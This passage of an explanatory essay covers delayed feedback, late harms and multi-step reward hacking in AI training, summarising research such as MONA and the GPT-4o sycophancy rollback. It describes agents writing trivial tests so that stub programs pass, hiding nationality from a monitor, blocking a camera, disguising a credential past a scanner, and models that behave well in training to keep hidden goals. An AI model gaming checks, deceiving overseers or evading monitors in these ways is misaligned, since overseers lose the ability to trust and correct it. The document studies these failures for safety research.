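The poor results persist even when no information is hidden and there are no unpredictable partners. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) had 49 people, including company presidents and students trained in economics and control theory, each manage a simulated industry alone. The screen showed every variable, including orders still to be delivered, and there was no time limit. Demand rose once, from 450 to 500 units. The score was the average gap between desired production and capacity, so lower was better. The best possible response restored balance in five periods and scored 19. Participants averaged 591, or 432 without one extreme case, and the best participant scored 78. Only four restored balance within the simulation's 36 periods.

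The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose refusing the riskiest 5% of applicants on day 90 would be enough to stop the harmful loans. On day 120, defaults haven't fallen, so the lender refuses another 5%, and on day 150 another 5%. The defaults stop on day 180, but by then the lender has needlessly turned away 45,000 people. It may never discover this, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

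Experience doesn't necessarily help. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed participants, including experienced managers, toward strategies with quick returns. The managers also trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, so they did worse when those beliefs didn't fit the task. In the beer game, most players blamed their troubles on the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the true figures.

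These are laboratory games, and a lender that knows the delay can do the calculation that the players neglected. It should expect ten defaults a day from old loans until day 180, and treat only a departure from that number as new information about those loans. A program could track this automatically.

### How much delay costs a perfect bookkeeper

Delay is costly even for a learner that never forgets what is on its way. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, measured the cost as regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by always using the best single option in hindsight:

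$$R_n = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t).$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the reward option $a$ would bring in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the option the learner chose. Suppose the lender picks one of two lending policies each day and sees that day's result 90 days later.

If the environment is random, each day's conditions are an independent draw from the same distribution, like rolls of the same dice. A result from 90 days ago is then as informative about tomorrow as one from yesterday. The learner can store results as they arrive and use them in any order, so delay costs it only the extra days it spends on a worse policy while results are outstanding. Joulani and colleagues show that

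$$\text{regret with delay} \le \text{regret without delay} + \sum_a \Delta_a G_a,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is how much worse option $a$ is than the best one, and $G_a$ is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for it. With a fixed delay, $G_a$ can't exceed the delay, however long the learner runs. The cost of delay is therefore added once.

In an adversarial environment, conditions may change in any way at all, including the worst possible one. This can happen without an enemy, for example when the economy shifts, though fraudsters who adapt to the lender's policy would also qualify. An old result may now be misleading, and the learner can no longer shuffle results freely. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner in rotation, with each copy waiting for its own result before it chooses again. A delay of $\tau$ rounds requires $\tau+1$ copies, and each of them handles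 only one round in $\tau+1$. If $f(n)$ is the limit on regret over $n$ rounds without delay, the limit with delay is

$$(\tau+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right), \quad \text{which is } \sqrt{\tau+1}\,\sqrt{n} \text{ when } f(n)=\sqrt{n}.$$

In an adversarial environment, delay multiplies the regret. Suppose daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, one policy is worse than the other by 0.1 a day in the random case, and the limit on regret over $n$ days without delay is $\sqrt{n}$. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, that limit is about 60. A 90-day delay raises it to at most 69 in a random environment but to 576 in an adversarial one, where each of the 91 copies of the algorithm gets only about 40 chances to learn.

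A cleverer method can't always avoid this. If conditions change every 91 days and stay the same in between, each period is over by the time its first result arrives. The learner has in effect made about 40 decisions, each with 91 days of consequences. This argument proves that the multiplication is unavoidable when the learner can see afterwards how every option would have done. Joulani and colleagues expected the same pattern when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, but they had no proof.

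Lending probably lies between these extremes, since most borrowers change slowly and a few try to outwit the lender. The calculation also leaves out how the lender's policy affects who applies next. Later research, such as *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), includes such effects by studying Markov decision processes, in which each decision can change the situation the learner faces next.

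The favourable result for random environments also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Long-horizon harms often violate this assumption because the benefits arrive first. A loan brings in fees in its first month and may not go bad until its fourth, so early results make generous lending look better than it is. Training on those results may favour strategies whose harm appears later.

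### When learning from mistakes is enough

A system that learns from its mistakes has to make them first. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes when that is acceptable. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

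If this holds, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every unusual situation. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the developer keeps training it on the decisions that arise, and its behaviour improves before the losses add up to much. The remaining difficulty is scoring the decisions correctly.

Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. The stakes $\rho$ are the most that any one decision can change the value of the future, assuming good decisions afterwards. The latency $k$ is how many decisions the system makes before training can take account of an earlier one. The aim is for the system's total result over $T$ decisions to fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than about

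$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}.$$

The product $\rho k$ is the damage the system can do before retraining. Since the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The mathematics covers only convex training problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

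The argument fails if the developer has to wait to score a decision. Christiano first assumes that the developer can immediately calculate a decision's full value, including its later effects. If the lender could do this and retrained its system every night, $k$ would be 10,000 decisions. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000, the system could do at most $10 million of damage before retraining. But if the score depends on whether the borrower defaults, training can't take account of a decision for 90 days. That raises $k$ to about 910,000 decisions and the possible damage to $910 million. At the usual error rate the loss would be closer to $1 million, but low stakes are supposed to protect the lender even when the system suddenly starts behaving much worse.

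A situation can therefore stop being low-stakes without any single decision becoming more dangerous. Shorter definitions of low stakes tend to leave this out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a low-stakes situation as one in which no single action is catastrophic, and the lender's system fits that description with or without the delay. For high-stakes situations, the paper proposes generating examples that make a model fail and training on those, but this works for late harms only if someone can recognise the failure before the harm appears.

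Christiano anticipated this difficulty, writing that the best decision may depend on facts about which we get no feedback "until years later". He proposes a lower standard. A well-behaved system couldn't know those facts either, so it is fairer to ask whether the AI system does as well as a well-behaved one in expectation, given what anyone could know at the time. The developer would score each loan today by its expected consequences, and the latency would go back to one night.

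This is a good reply to the charge that the system should have foreseen what no one could have known. But it makes training depend on forecasts. If those are consistently wrong about some kind of loan, training will reinforce the error every night until borrowers default. The system may also be able to foresee a harm that the person scoring it can't. Christiano thinks a good score probably requires something like knowing what the model knows, which is itself a hard research problem. The reply therefore depends on solving much of the problem of predicting consequences.

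A later commenter on the post declares low-stakes alignment solved in practice. Even if that is true when mistakes show up quickly, we can infer little from it about a system whose mistakes take months to appear. Christiano warns that low stakes can be frightening. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the world could deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none large enough to alarm anyone.

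### Which action caused the harm?

So far, we have assumed that anyone could recognise a default that the system had caused. Joulani and colleagues make a similar assumption, since every result in their model has a time stamp that identifies the decision behind it. Real harms seldom come with information that links them to a particular decision.

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. Suppose the lender's system approved a loan in March, raised the borrower's limit in April and moved the payment date in May, and the borrower defaulted in June. Any one of these decisions may have contributed to the default, or only the three together. If training penalises them all equally, it will discourage some harmless ones. These errors average out over enough cases, but each case takes months to complete.

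Companies had this problem before they used AI. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* points out that a company's actions often affect its performance by changing its resources and skills, which takes time. The company's current results therefore partly reflect earlier decisions, but formal theories of how organisations learn typically assume that actions affect results immediately.

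Other causes of the same harm also make the system's effect hard to isolate. Suppose 200 borrowers a day default because of illness, lost jobs or other misfortunes, and the AI system adds ten. The daily number varies by about 14 by chance, so the increase is too small to detect on any one day. If the lender knows the normal rate exactly, it needs about 18 days of defaults before the excess reaches three times what chance would typically produce. But if a slightly weaker economy raises ordinary defaults by 5%, that also adds ten a day, and the lender may blame the system for it.

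The lender can separate the two by assigning some applications at random to its old procedure. A weak economy affects both groups, so a lasting difference between them suggests that the system is the cause. The table assumes that the old procedure makes none of the harmful decisions, and it uses the same standard of evidence throughout.

| Comparison | Days of defaults needed | Day of the alarm | Harmful decisions by then |
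|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stable default rate | 18 | 108 | 1,080 |
| 10% of applications go to the old procedure | 196 | 286 | 2,574 |
| 50% of applications go to the old procedure | 71 | 161 | 805 |

With a small comparison group, detecting a problem takes so long that the harm more than doubles. An even split also delays the alarm, but it results in the fewest harmful decisions because the system handles only half the applications. The lender would have to set up the split before it had any reason to suspect a problem, and would give up half the benefit of the new system while the split lasted.

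### When the model has already gone

By the time the lender identifies the cause, it may no longer be using the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to retire it from ChatGPT that October. If the lender also replaced its model after about six months, about half of the model's harmful decisions would come to light after it had been replaced. If the delay were a year, as with nurses who resign because of poor rosters, all of them would come to light too late.

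For the first 90 days after a lender switches to a new model, every default comes from a loan the old model approved. A manager who compares defaults before and after the switch will blame the new model for the old one's mistakes, or conclude that the switch made no difference. If defaults fall three months later, she may credit a fix she made in the meantime.

The new model may have the same fault as the old one. If the fault came from training data or a scoring rule that the developer reused, the new model probably has it too, and the harms it causes have yet to appear. If the fault was specific to the old model, correcting the new one for it could make good decisions worse. An investigator can check by giving both models the applications that went wrong. She needs access to the old model, which a developer may keep after withdrawing it from a product, and to the instructions, tools and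 customer data that the model had on the day of each decision. If the lender recorded only the decision and the date, she may be able to identify the model responsible but not reproduce what it did.

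## Does training reward harmful strategies that pay off later, and can that be prevented?

A harmful strategy can persist after a change of model if the developer's scoring rule still rewards it. Such a strategy is especially hard to catch when the reward comes several steps after the harmful action, because each step may look acceptable to whoever scores it. In experiments at Google DeepMind, a language model learned such strategies through ordinary reinforcement learning, though only over two steps. The researchers prevented this with a training method that ignores later results, so the model also fails to learn some good strategies.

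### How a later reward reinforces an earlier action

Reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action according to the return that follows it. For an action at step $i$, the return is

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

An action with a low reward of its own can still become more likely if it makes high rewards possible later.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A reviewer scores the tests. The program's reward is the share of the tests it passes, minus a penalty for length. The agent can write thorough tests or trivial ones. It can then write a proper program, which passes every test but loses 0.4 for its length, or a one-line stub that does almost nothing. The stub passes all the trivial tests but only a tenth of the thorough ones. For simplicity, let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 1.

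| Tests | Program | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Proper | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Thorough | Stub | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Trivial | Proper | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | Stub | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The useless program earns the highest return. The reviewer preferred the thorough tests, and her score counted toward the return, but the agent gains 0.4 at the second step by writing trivial tests and loses only 0.1 at the first. Once the agent has learned which program suits which tests, it earns 1.8 with trivial tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so training makes trivial tests more likely. Discounting would reverse this only with a $\gamma$ below 0.25, and such an agent would give almost no weight to rewards more than two or three steps ahead. The reviewer could also reverse it by scoring the trivial tests below 0.5, but she would have to see what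 was wrong with them.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary but not enough alone. In its example, an agent that writes honest tests and then a stub gets a return of 1.0, and one that writes trivial tests and then a proper program gets 1.4. Both get less than an agent that does both steps honestly, while an agent that combines trivial tests with a stub gets more.

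Scoring every step separately, which developers call process supervision, doesn't solve the problem by itself. The reviewer in the example already scored each step, but as long as training adds later rewards to earlier ones, the agent learns both to satisfy her at each step and to collect the later reward.

### Do short tasks produce long plans?

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems with long-range goals would have much advantage over people who use AI for short tasks. They accept that someone may build such systems, but argue that the world is chaotic, so extra intelligence helps less and less as plans reach further ahead. For example, elaborate weather models beat simple ones over days and weeks, but not beyond that. A company run by a person with AI engineers might therefore compete quite well with a company run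 by an AI.

They also think long tasks are hard to learn by reinforcement. If a reward arrives only at the end, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. The argument was stronger in 2022, when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Agents now do tasks that take people days, so many mistakes evidently aren't dead ends, at least in software.

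The argument from chaos is also weaker for slow harms than for AI takeover, the essay's subject. The attacker who spent more than two years gaining control of xz Utils needed patience and took opportunities as they came up, but didn't need to forecast anything complicated.

One of Barak and Edelman's examples is close to the one in the table. An AI software developer gets a reward whenever its program passes the tests, and in use it also writes tests for its own future work. The worry is that it might write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and collect high rewards afterwards. Barak and Edelman call this worry unfounded because training rewards each task separately, so nothing in it favours a sacrifice now for a gain on a later task. They point to GPT-3, an early language model that was rewarded in training for predicting the next word. After a few bad predictions at the start,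 it could have made its later words very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, but it didn't.

Their reasoning is sound only if the test and the later program belong to separate training attempts. Within a single attempt, the later reward does reinforce the faulty test. Developers now train agents on long tasks with many steps, so this happens more often than it did with GPT-3.

Critics commenting on the essay argued that even a developer who wants only short tasks may be pushed toward longer ones. One of them imagines a company that trains an AI to write code for its business. The company could judge the code without running it, but running it and watching what happens in the first hour works better. This also rewards code that hides errors from the logs or discourages users from complaining. A month later, the company discovers some of these tricks and trains the AI not to use them.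 The AI may then learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover within a month.

This selection can be strong. Suppose that of 100 candidate versions of the AI, 90 tamper whenever it improves the first hour's figures, five tamper only when no later check would reveal it, and five never tamper. A check after a month removes the 90. The patient tamperers were 5% of the candidates and are now half of those left, and the check can't distinguish them from the five that never tamper. Repeating the check wouldn't help, and checking after a year might only select for versions that are even more patient.

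The critic put the chance of a serious problem of this kind at about 40%, which he called a wild guess. Edelman answered that it would require companies to ignore the danger and the AI to hide its actions almost perfectly. He expected some of the damage to be visible and to alarm people, since a misaligned AI harms the company that uses it much as a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts would. The critic agreed that the damage would be noticeable at first. But he argued that a company can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt its profits, and that these quick repairs select for harmful strategies that the company doesn't notice.

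Barak suggested avoiding the problem by separating training from use, so that the AI has no stake in what happens to the code it delivers, and by giving separate AI systems narrow goals that people can measure. The critic liked having many systems check each other, but he compared it to a layperson supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good today, and doubted that the layperson could settle their arguments.

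A second mechanism in the same discussion requires no late feedback. A model that had acquired a long-range goal might behave well throughout training so that training would not change the goal. Its scores would look like those of a model without such a goal. The critic gave this a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes. Edelman thought it plausible but very hard to predict, and argued that a model whose only goal is a good score on the current task should learn faster, because it doesn't have to work out each time why good behaviour serves a hidden goal.

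Rohin Shah, who leads work on AI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He agrees that developers could easily train AI systems to deceive by accident. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", never over a year. The natural prediction, in his view, is therefore a system that cheats to get a high score by the end of the week, not one that tries to take over the world, which would serve only a much longer-term goal. Shah grants that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones and knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't think we should expect it by default.

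That seems a reasonable default, but it provides little reassurance about the harms discussed here. At one step every ten seconds, a week is about 60,000 steps, which is enough for strategies that no reviewer could follow. A system also doesn't need an ambitious goal to cause harm that appears only after its training run has ended, as with the lender's bad loans. OpenAI has said that its long-running models may act for weeks, but it was describing how people use them, not how long the training runs were.

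Training that counts later results can punish late harms, but it also rewards strategies that look good until the end of the period it measures. Training that ignores later results doesn't reward those strategies, but it doesn't punish late harms either.

### Foresight from the overseer

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is an attempt to avoid that choice. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, and the overseer supplies the foresight by adding a forecast of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ to maximise the expected return $G_i$. MONA chooses it to maximise

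$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer may take as long as she likes over her forecast and may even commission research, but she must not look at what the action actually led to.

In practice, the developer lets the agent do the whole task, splits the record into single steps, and adds the approval to each step's reward. Training then treats each step as a complete task. In the table above, the reviewer's score for the tests acts as approval, since tests matter only for the program they make possible. Under MONA, thorough tests earn 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, whatever reward the program earns later. The agent learns to write thorough tests, and then learns that a proper program passes them.

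Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on the agent's incentives as a theorem. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it affects, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward that counts in choosing the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning all later rewards count, and

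$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

is such a path for every later step $j$. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count, and no arrow leads back to them from a later state. The agent has an incentive to control the state its action immediately affects, its immediate reward and its approval, but nothing after that.

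Under the theorem, training doesn't reward the agent for steering the future beyond what the overseer approves, though the agent's actions may still affect the future. The agent also still has a reason to win approval dishonestly, for example by making a useless step look promising.

MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will never carry out a multi-step hack, because the agent can complete the first half by accident. If the coding agent happened to write trivial tests, the stub would earn 1.0 and the proper program 0.6, so even MONA would train it to write the stub in that situation. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They also warn that a model may have acquired lasting aims in some other way, and could pursue them over many steps even if reinforcement learning never rewarded it for doing so. This is the critic's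 second mechanism, which MONA does not address.

A short-sighted agent can still perform well. Suppose a chess player rates each possible move by how well she would do if she took over the game afterwards. An agent that always picks her highest-rated move will play at least as well as she does, and perhaps better, because it benefits from her judgement of every option at every turn. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for any overseer who rates actions by her own expected results, assuming her ratings are accurate and training works perfectly. If the chess player could instead rate moves by how a perfect player would continue, the agent would play perfectly.

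### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the tasks that used a language model, both methods received the same step-by-step scores. In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote the program. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt described it as a bad programmer and asked for an incorrect solution.

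A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's score. Each method had ten training runs with different random seeds.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than MONA during training, but its programs did worse on good tests that the agent had never seen. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The agent trained with MONA kept improving on the unseen tests, and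 for the sorting problem it wrote a program that sorted the list.

The ordinary agent showed signs of trouble well before its cheating became obvious. At 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were getting better at programming. But on a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to those tests.

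MONA's success here seems to have depended partly on how Gemini already behaved. The scoring model didn't mark down trivial tests, so approval gave the agent no particular reason to write varied ones. Gemini seems to have written reasonably varied tests by default, and MONA removed the training pressure that would have changed this. The same approval might not have been enough for a model that wrote worse tests by default.

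### Hidden information in loan decisions

In the second task, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged invented loan applications. It wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A fixed copy of the model monitored the summaries and subtracted up to 1 point for any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The decision earned +1 if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it didn't.

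The researchers built a bias into the recorded answers. They agreed with the applicant's finances 70% of the time and with nationality every time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

while one that used it could reach 1. Over five runs with each method, the MONA agent came close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent went well above it. Both almost completely avoided penalties from the monitor, with averages below 0.002.

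The ordinary agent had learned to convey the nationality in its summaries without stating it. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply because its decisions followed the false nationality, while the MONA agent's score barely changed.

This result shows that a later reward can teach an agent to use forbidden information (here, nationality) without the monitor noticing. It is weaker evidence that the monitor's penalties caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality, and still passed it on covertly. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began.

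They also tested whether the hack required two cooperating steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and letting it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent itself, so at that stage the agent was mostly writing summaries that would sway any reader. Later the copy fell behind, which means the agent had learned to write summaries that it could read better than others could. Because the multi-step hack grew out of a simpler one, an overseer who tested for hidden cooperation early in training would have found little.

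### The blocked camera

Language models are expensive to train on long tasks, so the third experiment used a small simulated world. An agent on a 4×4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. An attempt lasts at most 50 moves, which lose at most 0.5 points in total, so blocking the camera to get the second point always gives a higher score.

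In this world, the researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly and vary how many moves ahead the agent looked (its horizon). They based approval on the future score of a policy that pushes in one box and stops, and added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. An agent that looked one move ahead, which is MONA, did not block the camera. Agents blocked it more often the further ahead they looked. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job properly, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it mostly did the job without cheating.

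When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. So the short horizon mostly prevents the cheating, and the approval makes the agent useful.

Repeating the comparison with a neural network gave the same contrast, averaged over ten runs. In another test, MONA training started from a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network stopped blocking it in about as many steps as a new network needs to learn the task, so MONA doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

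A developer can choose a horizon between these extremes by counting the next $M$ rewards in full, adding approval for the position after that, and ignoring the rest. Ordinary discounting, by contrast, still counts large late rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that arrives 20 steps later counts for about 12, whereas a five-step cutoff ignores it. The agent could safely look further ahead in a version of the world where it needed two or three boxes to block the camera. Outside a simulation, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the developer would have to guess cautiously.

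In a fourth task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of doing this, some of them inventive, and earned more when they did. But they always went back to honest bidding, so MONA had no lasting scheme to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, which had longer attempts and two agents learning at once. The result still slightly supports Barak and Edelman's view that long schemes are hard to learn through training.

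### Where approval comes from

All of this depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The more her approval reflects what actually happens after the action, the more MONA becomes like ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods for deciding approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
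| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Rules out plans she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on, without watching | She may misjudge it |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| She finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
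| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the agent finish the task for real | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They generally favour the second method, which they used in the two experiments with language models.

They also tested an option further down the list. In the loan task, they replaced the rating of each summary with the result of a simulated continuation, in which a fixed copy of Gemini read the summary and made the decision. Because the copy never learned, the agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions. But it quickly learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality without detecting that it was doing so, and the scores again depended on the applicant's nationality.

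This is a problem because simulating the consequences is the obvious way to improve an overseer's forecast. The problem also counts against methods such as RLHS, which shows raters simulated outcomes before they rate an action. A simulation is safer as a check on one proposed action than as a source of reward, because training reinforces whatever makes the simulated result look good.

MONA, in the second row, removes the reward for setting up a late payoff, but it can still reward actions that cause late accidents, because it relies on the overseer's foresight. If she doesn't know that the weekly backup uses an old access key, she will approve deleting the key, and the agent will learn to delete such keys.

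### What MONA can't prevent, and what it costs

Deleting the key is also a single step, and MONA does not prevent reward hacking within one step. For example, a chatbot that flatters its user gets its reward immediately. In the programming task, the agent could have cheated in the second step alone by writing a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect such tricks more easily than tricks spread over several steps, if each step is small enough to judge.

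The choice of step size therefore affects safety. If one step is a single command, the overseer has a good chance of understanding it, but a long task contains thousands of steps for her to rate. Making each step a day's work leaves her far fewer to rate, but lets the agent fit a whole multi-step hack inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage by itself, but they admit that nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

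MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The MONA paper's example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder and understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer rating each move in advance would have rated it poorly, and MONA would have taught the program not to play it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the score is only a rough measure of what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may be exploiting the score, and the overseer often can't tell which.

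Companies may be reluctant to use MONA because it can lower the scores they watch. In both tasks with language models, MONA produced the agent that the researchers wanted, but its measured score was lower than that of the agent that cheated. The researchers knew that the higher score was false only because they had unseen tests in one task and had built the bias themselves in the other. A company that had only the training scores would choose the agent that cheats.

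In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems in use at the time. They recommended first trying better monitoring and the usual practice of changing the reward whenever somebody notices a hack. This practice assumes that the overseer can recognise bad behaviour, correct it without spoiling the agent, replace the agent, and do all of this before serious damage occurs. When harms take a long time to appear, the overseer may not recognise the bad behaviour, or may not act in time to prevent serious damage, even if the agent is no cleverer than she is.

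They also described how monitoring might backfire. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts sending out malware, and a scanner catches it. If the scanner's alarms are then used in training, the agent may learn to compress the malware so that the scanner no longer recognises it. Under MONA it would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the file wouldn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar in 2026 when it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner, although OpenAI's account doesn't establish that training had rewarded this.

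They advised considering MONA early wherever a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. Since then, one of Anthropic's monitors has flagged only about 1% of a model's actions in a real break-in, so developers now have good reason for that distrust. This doesn't show that MONA would work on such models. The experiments with language models covered only two steps and used a model that is now two years old, and nobody can rate every command in a ten-hour run by hand.

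### Replacing the perfect overseer

A program would have to do most of the rating, and it would make mistakes. The camera experiment avoided this problem by calculating approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), by an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval with approval learned from examples.

Heath trained two simple statistical models on recorded moves. One estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to the hack, and he used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. The table compares his best result with the figures for the original neural-network experiment. He took those figures from data that Google DeepMind had released and did not repeat the full training, so they confirm what the original runs found but do not independently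 replicate it.

| Training method | Attempts with the hack (%) | Attempts with the intended behaviour (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 | About 1 million |
| MONA, calculated approval | 0.0 | 99.9 | About 1 million |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 | 1,536 |

With learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended in only about one attempt in eight. As with the reversed forecasts that made agents look perfectly safe, an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent anything.

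The training was also roughly 650 times shorter than in the original, and most settings had only one run. With a million steps, the agent might have learned the task properly, or it might have found moves that the two statistical models wrongly rated as good. The second possibility matters more for MONA's future because a learned overseer makes the same mistakes every time, and an agent can learn to exploit them with a single action, which MONA does not prevent.

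## Can earlier evidence stand in for a late outcome?

An overseer usually has to judge a system before the consequences of its actions appear, so she relies on earlier evidence, such as users' ratings or the results of the first few weeks. This works as long as the early evidence predicts the late outcome. Training can make it a worse predictor by teaching the system to improve the early evidence alone.

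### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

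Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and released the model.

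The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A good result therefore partly reflected that training rather than any benefit to users.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, roughly three to notice the problem and two to respond. That is quick, but some of the roughly 500 million people using ChatGPT each week may already have acted on the model's advice in ways they couldn't take back, such as quitting a job or sending an angry message. OpenAI gives no estimate of such harm.

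OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

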